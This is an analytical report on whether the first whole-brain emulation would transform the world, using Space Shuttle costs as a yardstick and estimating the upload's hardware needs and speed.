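# Would a slow, barely self-modifying upload change the world? Speed, cost and self-improvement of the first emulated person

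## What an early upload is, and why people disagree about it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed method for reproducing a particular person's mind on a computer. A team would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the brain did. The running program is called an upload, and nobody has made one. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, neuroscientists have built basic models that cover all the neurons of a worm, a young zebrafish or a fruit fly, but none contains everything an emulation needs.

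People who take uploading seriously disagree about what the first upload would do to the world. Some expect it to set off a rapid transformation of technology and the economy. Others expect an expensive feat that changes little, which is how critics often describe the Space Shuttle. The two sides tend to have different machines in mind, so it helps to start with how engineers would make an upload.

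### What an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave a detailed early account of the method. They distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does outwardly, while an emulation also reproduces the internal steps that lead to it. In their notation a system has a state x(t), which changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, and a rule g turns the state into outputs:

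x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once each state of one system is matched to a state of the other.

Taken strictly, this definition would exclude brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error would grow until the copy and the original diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an upload would not repeat the original's every thought, but it would only do things the original might have done.

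The scan has to record which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. The LessWrong writer djbinder gives the scale in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026). A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other. To tell the synapses apart, a microscope must resolve details of roughly 15 nanometres. At about 100 bits per synapse, the wiring would take about two petabytes to store. The raw images would take about half a million times as much.

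Current methods fix the tissue chemically, slice or expand it, and photograph it under microscopes. This destroys the brain, so a team that later discovers it failed to record some important molecule cannot go back and look. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes gentler possibilities, such as tiny robots that learn to imitate neurons one by one and then replace them, but the technology for these does not exist.

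A scan also records the brain at only one moment. To simulate the brain's activity, engineers need rules for how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with use. The response takes milliseconds, and neuroscientists have had tested equations for it for decades. The changes in connections, called plasticity, let a brain learn and remember, and they are harder to model. Some last about a second, others build up over minutes or hours, and whole synapses form and disappear over days and weeks.

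djbinder regards the slower kinds of plasticity as the critical uncertainty. The microscopes that can resolve a synapse destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses change over several days in an intact brain. A model that leaves out lasting plasticity is a frozen emulation. It can react to what happens, but it cannot form new long-term memories, and djbinder expects its behaviour to remain plausible for seconds or minutes at most. If the model includes plasticity but gets the rules slightly wrong, the result might resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but with altered moods and habits of learning.

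Current models of the fruit fly brain are still missing a lot. In 2024 a group at UC Berkeley published a model built on the exact wiring of the fly's 140,000 neurons. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from feeding flies reasonably well. To get this result they silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate, as Schons points out.

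An emulation also needs a computer that can hold the state of every synapse and update it quickly, which for a human brain would mean a large data centre. It needs a body too, physical or virtual. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) thought that an upload cut off from the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, but that crude fingers and crude eyes or ears might be enough for work such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

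It is less clear how much of the body the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain and some parts of the body are enough. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, objected that the brain has no clear boundary. Stress hormones and a growth factor released by working muscles affect mood and learning, so a model without them would be incomplete. Including them would make an upload harder to build but not impossible, since engineers could model these signals as additional inputs.

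### The upload in dispute

Hanson, an economist, compares uploading to porting a program from one computer to another. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it was written in. In the same way, a team that understood neurons and synapses could copy a mind without knowing how they produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that the method needs little understanding of the whole, but add that the team must know enough to decide which data matter and to test the result.

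Suppose such a team succeeds once. Sandberg and Bostrom grade emulations by what they achieve. At the low end, a program shows only brain-like activity, such as sleeping and waking states. At the high end, it keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills and can do that person's job. Assume the first upload reaches the high end, with working plasticity, and thinks as the original did. Whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original are separate questions.

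An upload's speed ratio is the number of seconds of thought it has for each second of clock time. An upload with a ratio of 1 thinks as fast as a human, and one with a ratio of 0.01 takes a little over four days to do an hour's thinking. The upload people disagree about has a ratio of about 1 or lower.

It also cannot redesign itself. Self-modification means any change, beyond ordinary learning, that an upload makes to the program or data that make up its mind. Some changes need no understanding of the brain, such as altering its speed, returning to a saved state or imitating the effect of a drug. Hanson expected people to try crude changes of this kind early on, rerunning each experiment from the same starting point. Improving the upload's memory or judgement would be harder, because somebody would have to know which of the trillions of stored values to alter.

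There are good reasons to expect the first upload to be slow and barely able to modify itself. If its makers copy a brain without understanding it, they cannot improve the resulting mind, and it may also run slowly. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most of the experts thought that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two of them suggested that early emulations might have to model even finer detail, the states and positions of protein complexes, even if later ones could manage with much less. Each finer level requires far more computing, so a team that does not yet know which details it can safely drop has to keep them and accept a slower emulation.

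### Two expectations

The case for a rapid transformation begins with how easily software can be copied. A human worker takes two decades to raise and train, whereas a copy of an upload can start work at once with all the original's skills. Hanson concluded in 1994 that the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them, if someone paid, and he predicted a "sharp transition" to an economy dominated by uploads. In 2008, he returned to the idea in "Emulations Go Foom", and the researcher Carl Shulman took it up in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". Both pieces were part of a debate that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published as a book. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a reviewer of Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* wrote that even one upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers if people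 can speed uploads up and copy them.

Other writers put more weight on an upload's ability to edit itself. They draw on the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better still. He called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". Cortese applied the idea to uploads in IEET's *Is Price-Performance the Wrong Measure for a Coming Intelligence-Explosion?* (2013). He suggested that a single upload might bring about the explosion long before computing became cheap enough for everyone to have one, because it could think faster, copy itself and modify itself more easily than a human can. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism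 Forum, also assumes that a true emulation could raise its own intelligence.

That step needs a separate argument, because Good's machine already surpasses every human, while a faithful upload is only as clever as the person it came from. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) points out that emulation is not obviously an "extendible" method, meaning one that produces more intelligent systems as people improve it. Past a certain point, better emulation only produces a closer copy. Chalmers still thought emulation could hasten an intelligence explosion, because emulated researchers on fast hardware or in large groups might find another route to greater intelligence sooner than biological humans would. That reason depends on speed or numbers, so it doesn't apply to a single slow upload.

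The opposite view is that the first upload would be a single expensive person whom nobody knows how to improve. In the fullest recent statement of this view, from 2026, djbinder argues that early emulations would run at roughly human speed, cost far more than human workers for the same thinking, and be very hard to make more intelligent. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and djbinder reasons that substantially raising someone's intelligence would be a much larger intervention with hard-to-predict effects. "Roughly human speed" here includes speeds up to about five times human speed, so an upload somewhat faster than the one described above would still fit this view.

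Hanson and djbinder disagree less than they seem to, because they start from opposite assumptions about whether uploads or human-level AI will come first. In Hanson's scenario, uploads arrive while human-level AI is still out of reach, so human labour remains valuable. djbinder expects AI to match humans first, and asks whether uploads would then make it any safer to develop still more capable AI. An upload with the same speed and running cost might therefore matter a great deal in Hanson's scenario and hardly at all in djbinder's.

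People also disagree about how suddenly emulation would arrive. Technology usually improves in small steps, but a participant in the reading group thought emulation would probably be an exception because it copies a finished design from nature, and the work would yield nothing useful until the copy ran. Another participant replied that scientists would learn useful principles from the brain along the way, and might build other capable systems before emulation became cheap. On that account, the change would be more gradual, and some of those principles would already be in use by the time the first upload ran.

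### The facts in dispute

The most measurable disagreement is about speed. Hanson expected uploads to run many times faster than human brains, while djbinder doubts that early ones could reach even ten times human speed. The first upload's speed depends heavily on whether scanning, the neuron model or computing hardware is ready last. If scanning or the neuron model is last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, leaving a hardware overhang, or spare computing power that lets the first upload run fast, or in many copies, from the start. If computing hardware is last, the first upload will appear as soon as some very large machine can run it at all, and it will probably be slow.

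The dispute about economic use is over whether a copy would earn more than it costs to run. Copying is technically easy once one upload exists, but each copy needs its own hardware, and nobody will pay to run copies that lose money. Hanson's argument requires running costs to fall below wages, but it does not require uploads to improve themselves. In his account, the upload era ends at about the time people learn to modify minds substantially. Proof that uploads could not become more intelligent would therefore not undermine his forecast, but it would remove one of the main supports for Cortese's.

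People disagree about self-modification because they disagree about how well scientists will understand the brain when the first upload runs. One member of the reading group listed human weaknesses that employers would soon engineer out of emulated workers, including wandering attention, the need for sleep and the inability to remember a twelve-digit number for five minutes. Another asked how anyone who had only a working emulation could make a worker who never lost focus. The first answered that neuroscientists would probably have explained attention well before emulation became possible. If so, the makers of the first upload could begin to improve it almost at once. If not, they would have to learn from the upload itself, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation to be an ideal test bed for such research. How quickly the makers learned would depend partly on how fast the upload ran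 and how many copies they could afford.

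## Setting the test: what the Space Shuttle achieved and what would count as pivotal

Whether a slow upload would change the world depends partly on what counts as changing it. The Space Shuttle is a convenient yardstick because NASA published its expectations before building the vehicle and then flew it for 30 years. The comparison with uploads is loose, and it is more useful as a source of measurements than as an argument.

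The Shuttle's main part was the orbiter, a winged spacecraft that launched with two boosters and a large fuel tank, then glided back to a runway. NASA reused the orbiters and boosters but let each tank burn up in the atmosphere.

### What NASA promised and what it delivered

President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle project in January 1972. In the press release that followed, *Planned Development of the Space Shuttle Vehicle* (1972), NASA estimated that a flight would cost less than $10 million and that putting a pound of cargo into space would cost $100, compared with $600 to $700 at the time. Nixon hoped operating costs would fall to as little as a tenth of those of existing rockets, and NASA expected the Shuttle to replace almost all of them.

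These savings depended on flying often. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the loss of the orbiter Columbia, NASA's case for the Shuttle assumed about 50 flights a year, which it could reach only if the Shuttle carried commercial, scientific and military satellites alike. The best year was 1985, with nine flights. NASA had planned to prepare a returned orbiter for its next flight in 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. The Shuttle flew 135 times between April 1981 and July 2011, an average of between four and five flights a year.

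Building the Shuttle went much better than running it. Development cost about 15 percent more than NASA had estimated, which the Board considered a small overrun for such a complex project. But NASA had kept development cheap partly by accepting higher running costs. T. A. Heppenheimer's history *The Space Shuttle Decision*, which NASA (2023) hosts online, reproduces the figures from March 1972. One design with liquid-fuelled boosters would have cost $6.2 billion to develop and $9.3 million per flight. NASA instead chose solid-fuel boosters, which raised the cost per flight to $10.4 million but cut development to $5.15 billion, below the White House's ceiling of $5.5 billion.

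*Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) cites a letter to *Nature* in which Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated that the United States spent more than $192 billion on the Shuttle from 1971 to 2010, in 2010 dollars. That is about $1.5 billion per launch, or $1.2 billion counting only the operational years from 1982. NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012) gives lower figures of $113.7 billion for the whole programme, not adjusted for inflation, and about $775 million to prepare and launch a mission in 2010.

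A third figure is far smaller. In 1993 Congress's auditors reported, in GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993), that the average flight cost $413.5 million, yet NASA expected to save only $44.4 million by dropping one. The gap arises because most of the money paid for facilities and staff that NASA needed however often it flew. A simple formula separates the two parts:

average cost per flight = F/n + m

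Here F is the yearly cost of keeping the programme going, n is the number of flights that year, and m is the extra cost of one more flight. NASA had promised $10 million in 1972 dollars, which is about $30 million in 1993 dollars by the price index in Pielke's table, and m was only about one and a half times that. F/n was the larger problem. In 2004 no Shuttle flew, and the programme still cost $5 billion in 2010 dollars. Total spending was similar in 1997 and 2007, but the eight flights in 1997 cost about $0.5 billion each, while the three in 2007 cost about $1.5 billion each.

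More flights would have lowered the cost of each one. According to Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), NASA was talking in the early 1970s about 48 flights a year. If the programme had made 48 flights in 1993 instead of seven, with the same facilities and permanent staff, each would have cost about $175 million in 2010 dollars, based on Pielke's totals and the auditors' figure for m. That is about a fifth of the actual cost, but still four times the 1972 promise.

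### What the Shuttle accomplished

Even so, the Shuttle achieved a lot. It carried 355 different people into space, and its crews retrieved, repaired and redeployed seven satellites or other payloads. It launched the probes Magellan, Galileo and Ulysses, which Scientific American's *Truckin' Up to Low Earth Orbit, Part 3* counts among its important contributions to astronomy. It also made the International Space Station possible. Assembling the station took more than 40 missions, according to ESA's *Building the International Space Station*. Russian rockets flew some of these, but Shuttles docked with the station 37 times.

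The Shuttle's best-known success is the Hubble Space Telescope. A crew released the telescope in 1990, and NASA soon found that the main mirror was the wrong shape. Astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993. Launius writes in *Twenty Years On Orbit* that the pictures then became more than ten times crisper. NASA's *Astronaut Missions to Hubble* records that five servicing missions in all repaired and upgraded the telescope, which was still working 36 years after its launch. Wesley Huntress, a former head of space science at NASA, told SpaceNews that Hubble alone would have made the whole programme worthwhile.

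People who worked on the Shuttle have good grounds for defending it. Robert Thompson, who managed the programme during its development, said in 2011 that the vehicle could do exactly what its designers had envisioned, though he conceded that some early cost projections had assumed unrealistic numbers of flights. Launius, then NASA's historian, called the Shuttle a magnificent machine and one of the most flexible spacecraft ever flown, but wrote that it had failed in a core objective, cheaper access to orbit. Even Pielke, who assembled the unflattering cost figures, compared asking whether the programme was worth $200 billion to an inkblot test.

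Critics point to what the money might have bought instead, and to the 14 astronauts who died in the Challenger and Columbia accidents. According to MIT Technology Review, Michael Griffin, who ran NASA in 2005, said the consensus was that the Shuttle had been "not the right path". The two sides agree on most of the facts. The Shuttle did remarkable things in space but did not make spaceflight cheap or routine. An upload could likewise have great scientific value but little effect on how most people live.

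### Why its effect stayed small

The most obvious reason was the price of reaching orbit. At NASA's 2010 figure of $775 million, a Shuttle carrying its full design load of 65,000 pounds would have cost nearly $12,000 a pound. Around the end of the Shuttle era, the typical price on other rockets was about $6,000 a pound, according to The Space Review. The comparison is a little unfair to the Shuttle, which also carried a crew and could bring cargo home, though most satellite owners needed neither.

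There were few buyers because of the price. In the early 1980s NASA charged commercial customers $42 million per launch, less than a third of the actual cost, to compete with the European rocket Ariane. The subsidy attracted business, and by the end of 1985 the Shuttle had launched 24 communications satellites and had orders for another 44. Then Challenger broke apart in January 1986. President Reagan ended commercial satellite launches on the Shuttle, and the Defense Department moved almost all of its future payloads to expendable rockets. Safety and politics, as well as price, drove the customers away, but the earlier orders are poor evidence of demand because NASA subsidized them so heavily.

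The Shuttle also did little to help anyone build a better one. After the Columbia accident, FlightGlobal's *The Columbia Shuttle disaster was a symptom* reported that NASA had tried to develop a successor and then admitted that a new reusable launcher was beyond its means for the time being. Its next plan was for a much more modest vehicle, perhaps little more than an Apollo-like capsule. An essay in The Space Review argues, on the contrary, that flying the Shuttle taught engineers a great deal about managing reusable vehicles, testing materials and working in space. That knowledge was real, but it did not make the next vehicle affordable, and the Shuttle could not do design work.

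None of these weaknesses ended the programme. The Columbia board found that Nixon had approved the Shuttle largely for jobs in key states and national prestige, not because of NASA's cost projections. Governments then funded it for four decades. A government or a rich owner might keep an upload running in the same way, so funding alone would be weak evidence of its importance.

### The first example and the mature technology

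Reusable rockets did become important, three decades after the Shuttle's first flight. The American company SpaceX recovers and reflies the first stage, or booster, of its Falcon 9 rocket but discards the upper stage. SpaceX made 25 launches in 2020 and reached its hundredth launch of 2026 by 18 August, according to Space Daily's *On 18 August, SpaceX logged its 100th launch of 2026* (2026). The Falcon 9 flew 165 missions in 2025, according to Space Daily's *We tend to think reusable rockets are still experimental* (2026). That is more than the Shuttle flew in its entire history. SpaceX also charges far less per pound of cargo than it cost to fly cargo on the Shuttle.

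Mogg's *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected* (2026) reported that one Falcon 9 booster had made its 37th flight by October 2026. Discovery, the most-flown Shuttle orbiter, made 39 flights in 27 years. Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026) warns against reading too much into the comparison, since the two vehicles did different jobs. A booster works for a few minutes and comes straight back, whereas Discovery carried people into orbit and had to survive re-entry at about 17,500 miles per hour. SpaceX succeeded partly because it chose to reuse the easier part of the rocket.

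Someone who judged reusable spaceflight by the Shuttle in 1990 would therefore have been wrong about the technology, even if they were right about the Shuttle itself. It is similarly easy to confuse the first upload with emulation as a whole. A disappointing first upload would not show that emulation will never matter, and a rich economy of uploads in 2100 would not show that the first one had been a turning point.

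To separate the two, one can compare the world with the first upload to one in which that team failed and the next team succeeded on its own schedule. If the next team was two years behind, the first upload brought uploading forward by at most two years. That head start might matter enormously if uploads improve or multiply very fast, but hardly at all otherwise. The first upload could also matter if its success persuaded investors to pay for the second.

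The Shuttle is hard to judge on this comparison. What engineers learned from it may have sped up the development of later reusable rockets. But the programme may also have delayed them by using several billion dollars a year that NASA could have spent on other designs.

### How an upload differs from an orbiter

In 1994, Hanson thought the consequences of uploads were much clearer than those of space travel. He thought so many other changes might come before space travel that nobody could say with much confidence how it would affect ordinary people. Some differences between the two technologies support his view.

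An upload is easy to copy, unlike a Shuttle orbiter. Endeavour, which replaced Challenger, cost about $1.7 billion, and each flight needed months of skilled work on the ground.

In the cost formula, F for an upload would be the yearly cost of the people who maintain the emulation and its virtual body, n would be the number of hours of work it sells, and m would be the cost of computing one more hour of thought. Copying raises n and so spreads F more thinly, which NASA never managed with the Shuttle, but it doesn't reduce m. The Shuttle had a tolerable m and a ruinous F/n, and an early upload might have the reverse. If the upload fills a large data centre, m could be most of the cost, and each extra copy would then lose as much money per hour as the first.

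That reversal favors uploads in the long run, because computing has become steadily cheaper. An upload that loses money on every hour in its first year might make a profit later with no change to the emulation. NASA could not expect a similar fall in costs, since much of its spending went on a large workforce. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle*, operations still employed the equivalent of nearly 16,000 full-time contract staff in 1994, after a 19 percent cut in two years.

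The other large difference is that an upload could help build its successor. The Shuttle could carry satellites and people, but an emulated neuroscientist or chip designer could work on the problems that make uploads slow and expensive. Still, one more researcher thinking at human speed or slower would add little to a field that already employs thousands.

### Four tests for an upload

The Shuttle's weaknesses suggest two tests, one for price and buyers and one for progress towards a successor. Two more cover effects on the world, because a technology can sell well without changing much. There are no standard thresholds, so those in the table are this report's own.

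| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Wide use | Within ten years of the first upload, customers buy as much upload work as a million full-time workers would do. They pay an unsubsidised price per person-hour, no higher than that of the cheapest alternative. |
| Self-acceleration | The uploads' own work at least halves the time it takes for their price per person-hour to halve, and does so twice in a row. |
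| Economic growth | Uploads add at least three percentage points a year to the growth of world output, for ten years. |
| Decisive advantage | For at least two years, the uploads' owner has a technological lead that all its rivals together could not overcome. |

In the first test, the price has to cover the owner's ongoing costs, including computing, electricity and support staff. It need not repay the original scan and research, because that money is already spent whether or not anyone uses the upload. The Shuttle would fail this test even with its development costs excluded. A million workers is a tiny share of the world's labour force, so an upload could pass the test without most people dealing with one.

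The second test is whether progress is self-reinforcing. Suppose cheaper computers alone would halve the price of an upload's work every two years. To pass, the uploads' research would have to shorten that halving time to one year or less. The test requires two such halvings in a row because a team might find one big saving in its early software and then run out of easy improvements.

World output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades, which doubles it in about 23 years. Three more percentage points would shorten that to about 12 years and leave the world economy a third larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been. A change of that size would be visible in ordinary statistics. It is also well short of the explosive growth some writers expect, so the threshold does not set an unfairly high bar for uploads.

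The fourth test covers technologies that matter without reaching a market. The first atomic bombs were extremely expensive and had one buyer, yet they changed relations between states within a few years. An upload might have a similar effect if its owner used it in secret to gain a lead in weapons or computing. The threshold is a lead of at least two years because an owner needs time to turn a technical lead into lasting power.

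The Shuttle passes none of the four tests. In this report, an upload is pivotal if it passes the third or the fourth. The first two identify the most likely routes to that result and would show up earlier, but passing them is not enough. The Falcon 9 has plenty of paying customers and has transformed the launch business, but it has had no visible effect on the growth of world output.

Other technologies complicate the measurement. If AI systems had already doubled the growth rate before anyone made an upload, only the further growth that uploads caused would count as their effect. The price test has a similar complication, because the cheapest alternative to an hour of an upload's work might be an AI system rather than a person.

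## Estimating how fast the first upload would run

An upload's speed depends on how much computing its brain model needs and how much its owner has. Suppose the model needs C operations to produce one second of brain activity, where an operation is one addition or multiplication, and the owner's computer performs R operations a second. Then

speed ratio = R/C

A computer that performs half the operations per second needed to run the model in real time can run the upload at half human speed at most. It may be slower, because the computer must also hold the whole brain in memory and pass signals between its chips. Estimating the speed takes four steps: choose how much detail to model, count the operations, work out the memory and communication needed, and compare these requirements with the available hardware.

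djbinder took these steps in the 2026 LessWrong memo, starting from figures in a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. One upload, djbinder concluded, would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, the Nvidia processors that AI companies buy in large numbers, and would run at up to about five times human speed. djbinder prepared the technical appendix largely with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls its estimates rough. The method is sound, but a check of the arithmetic points to a larger machine and a lower speed.

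### Choosing the level of detail

The leaky integrate-and-fire model needs the least computation of the neuron models in common use. It treats the cell as a leaky store of charge that fires when the charge passes a threshold, and it takes 4 to 40 operations to simulate each millisecond of activity. The Hodgkin–Huxley model follows the sodium and potassium currents that produce each spike, and takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Multi-compartment models divide the cell into linked pieces, so its branches can respond separately, and repeat the calculation for each piece.

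Nobody knows how much detail a faithful upload would need. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. On 20,000 H100s, an upload would run at more than a thousand times human speed at the low figure, but would take about 24,000 years to think for one second at the high figure. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about detail, and only experiments can settle it. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes using tests of what an emulation can do to help choose the level of detail.

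These figures are easy to confuse with estimates of how much computing any kind of program would need to do every mental task a human brain can do. In a 2020 report published by Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith's central figure for this was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which 15 H100s could supply. Emulating one person's neurons can take far more computing.

djbinder used the more detailed of two examples in the 2025 survey. Each neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and each synapse grows briefly stronger or weaker with recent use. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this is not an upper bound. It leaves out the slower chemical signals that alter mood and attention, the brain's supporting cells and all lasting plasticity. Some researchers think hundreds of compartments per neuron might be necessary, and the computing would grow in proportion.

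### Counting the operations

The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, short enough to follow the rise and fall of a single spike. At human speed that means 10,000 steps a second. Each neuron takes 345 operations per step and each synapse takes 8. For the whole brain:

neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

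The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98 percent of them for the synapses. An H100 performs 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so running the model at human speed would take about 209,000 H100s. The much higher speeds that manufacturers often advertise come from special circuits for multiplying large blocks of numbers, which AI systems do constantly and brain models hardly at all. The 2025 survey used those higher speeds when it judged a human brain to be within reach of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by xAI. Using ordinary operations, Colossus would run this model at about half human speed.

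Most synapse updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so if a program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, almost none of those updates coincide with an incoming signal. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and calculates in one step how far the synapse's state has decayed since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 a second for constant updating, so at one spike a second the synapses need about 800 times less arithmetic.

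The simulation as a whole gains much less. The voltages inside each neuron change continuously, so the program still has to update them at every step. Each spike also makes the chip access some 2,000 scattered places in memory, which processors of this kind do inefficiently. djbinder therefore assumes an overall saving of 10 to 50 times, with a central value of 25.

Adding lasting plasticity doubles the work, to the equivalent of 450,000 H100s, but storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the speed of the arithmetic, so the two adjustments roughly cancel out. With the 25-fold saving as well, the requirement falls to about 9,000 H100s. djbinder's figure is 5,000, apparently because the appendix counts the gain from shorter numbers twice. The difference does not affect the size of the machine, because memory needs far more chips than arithmetic does.

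### Fitting the brain into memory

An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but its state still has to be stored. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Lasting plasticity roughly doubles this, because each synapse also needs a record of its recent history, but storing the numbers at lower precision reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the brain would take about 44,000 of them. If the plasticity records need full precision, the total rises to 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips.

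djbinder's main text gives a range of 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips, yet puts the requirement at 10,000 to 40,000. The appendix reaches the lower numbers by pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. The central case of 20,000 chips assumes that pruning shrinks the brain to 2 petabytes, and the lowest case assumes 1 petabyte. Even then, simple division gives 25,000 and 12,500 chips, which djbinder rounds down.

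| Version of the model | What sets the size of the machine | H100s for one upload at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse updated at every step, no lasting plasticity | Arithmetic | 209,000 |
| The same, allowing for memory traffic | Moving data in and out of memory | 400,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Event-driven, shorter numbers, lasting plasticity | Memory capacity | 44,000 |
| The same, with about 40 to 70 percent of synapses deleted | Memory capacity | 12,500 to 25,000 |

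Pruning is a doubtful assumption for a first upload. djbinder acknowledges that nobody has validated it for detailed brain models, and the makers of the first upload would have little basis for deciding which synapses a particular person could lose. They could experiment once they had a working upload, but they would probably need the full 44,000 chips to get one.

Machines of that size already exist. Colossus could hold two such uploads, and djbinder estimates the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, are now the main obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

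### Why more chips do not simply buy more speed

The computer has 100 microseconds to complete each step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times. djbinder calculates that on 20,000 chips the neurons' arithmetic alone takes 11 microseconds per step. That machine therefore can't run at ten times human speed, but at five times it has about 9 microseconds left for the synapses and communication.

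This calculation omits the time chips spend fetching data. The 44,000-chip machine's memory can deliver at most about 130 petabytes a second. If every neuron fires once a second, synapse updates move 11 petabytes a second, but the accesses are so scattered that djbinder expects them to reach only 10 to 30 percent of the peak rate. They therefore take as long as 36 to 109 petabytes moved at the peak rate. Each neuron also has about twenty changing values, four for each compartment, and reading and writing them at every step adds another 69 petabytes a second. Dividing the memory's peak rate by the total gives a speed ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

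At three spikes a second, the ratio falls to between 0.3 and 0.7. Good programming could raise these figures, for example by advancing each neuron several steps before returning it to memory. If that eliminated the neuron traffic, the range at one spike a second would be 1.2 to 3.6, still below five.

An owner could spread the brain over more chips, so that each had less to do. But the chips also have to exchange spikes, and that takes time however many there are:

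time per step = W/n + L

Here W is the time one chip would need to do all the work in a step, n is the number of chips, and L is the time taken to exchange signals. Suppose that on 44,000 chips the work takes 90 microseconds and the exchange takes 10, so the upload runs at human speed. With ten times as many chips, the work takes 9 microseconds and the upload runs at about five times human speed. Another tenfold increase raises this to only about nine times, and adding more chips could never raise it past ten, because the exchange would still take 10 microseconds.

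L in this example is a guess, but real machines show the same pattern. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, tested brain-like networks on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Doubling the number of nodes (separate computers) from 9,216 to 18,432 made a half-brain network run only about one and a half times faster, because the calculation no longer took long enough to overlap with all of the communication. A single hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds. If every step had to wait for even one hop, the emulation could run at no more than about 93 times human speed.

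The brain's own delays loosen this limit. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, and messages in the LineShine network had an average of 76 steps to reach their destination. Feng and colleagues used this time to send messages while the chips were still calculating. But some messages were due on the next step, so the chips could never run far ahead of one another.

### What large simulations have managed

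Actual simulations have all run much more slowly than a brain. In 2013, researchers using Japan's K computer needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network about 1 percent of the brain's size, which is about 2,400 times slower than real time. A later team used the same machine to model a human-sized cerebellum, which helps control movement. That network had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, and it ran 578 times slower than real time.

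*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; final journal version 2024) reports a more recent run with 86 billion neurons, as many as a whole human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time with neurons firing 30 times a second, 79 times slower at 15 spikes a second, and 65 times slower at 7. djbinder's figure of 1/120 of real time is the slowest of these results. Lowering the firing rate from 30 to 7 cut the number of spikes by more than three quarters but the running time by less than half. Much of the work evidently did not depend on spikes, so event-driven methods would have saved less than a simple count of spikes suggests.

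This network was far simpler than an upload would be. Lu and colleagues used integrate-and-fire neurons with an average of at most about 1,000 incoming connections each, and left out signal delays and learning. They advanced the model in one-millisecond steps, ten times longer than those in djbinder's estimate. The wiring came from brain scans of one of the researchers, but such scans show only the broad routes between regions a few millimetres across, so the program filled in the individual connections at random. The model reproduced the rise and fall of activity in his scans quite well, but it contained none of his memories.

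The run also tests the operation-counting method. At 40 operations per millisecond each, the neurons would have needed about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at human speed. At 7 spikes a second and roughly 10 operations per delivery, the synapses would have needed about the same number. By this count, the simulation should have run at about twice human speed even if each processor performed only a trillion operations a second, which is low for such chips. It ran more than a hundred times slower than that. Lu and colleagues attribute this to memory access and the heavy traffic of spikes between processors.

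If arithmetic were the only limit, the 44,000-chip machine could run an upload at almost five times human speed. If the upload fell as far short of that limit as Lu's network did of its own, it would run at about a thirtieth of human speed. That is probably too pessimistic, since djbinder's savings already allow for some of these losses. Software could also improve a great deal. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) reported that, as of late 2025, no program for simple spiking networks on graphics processors could use a whole cluster and still meet neuroscientists' requirements.

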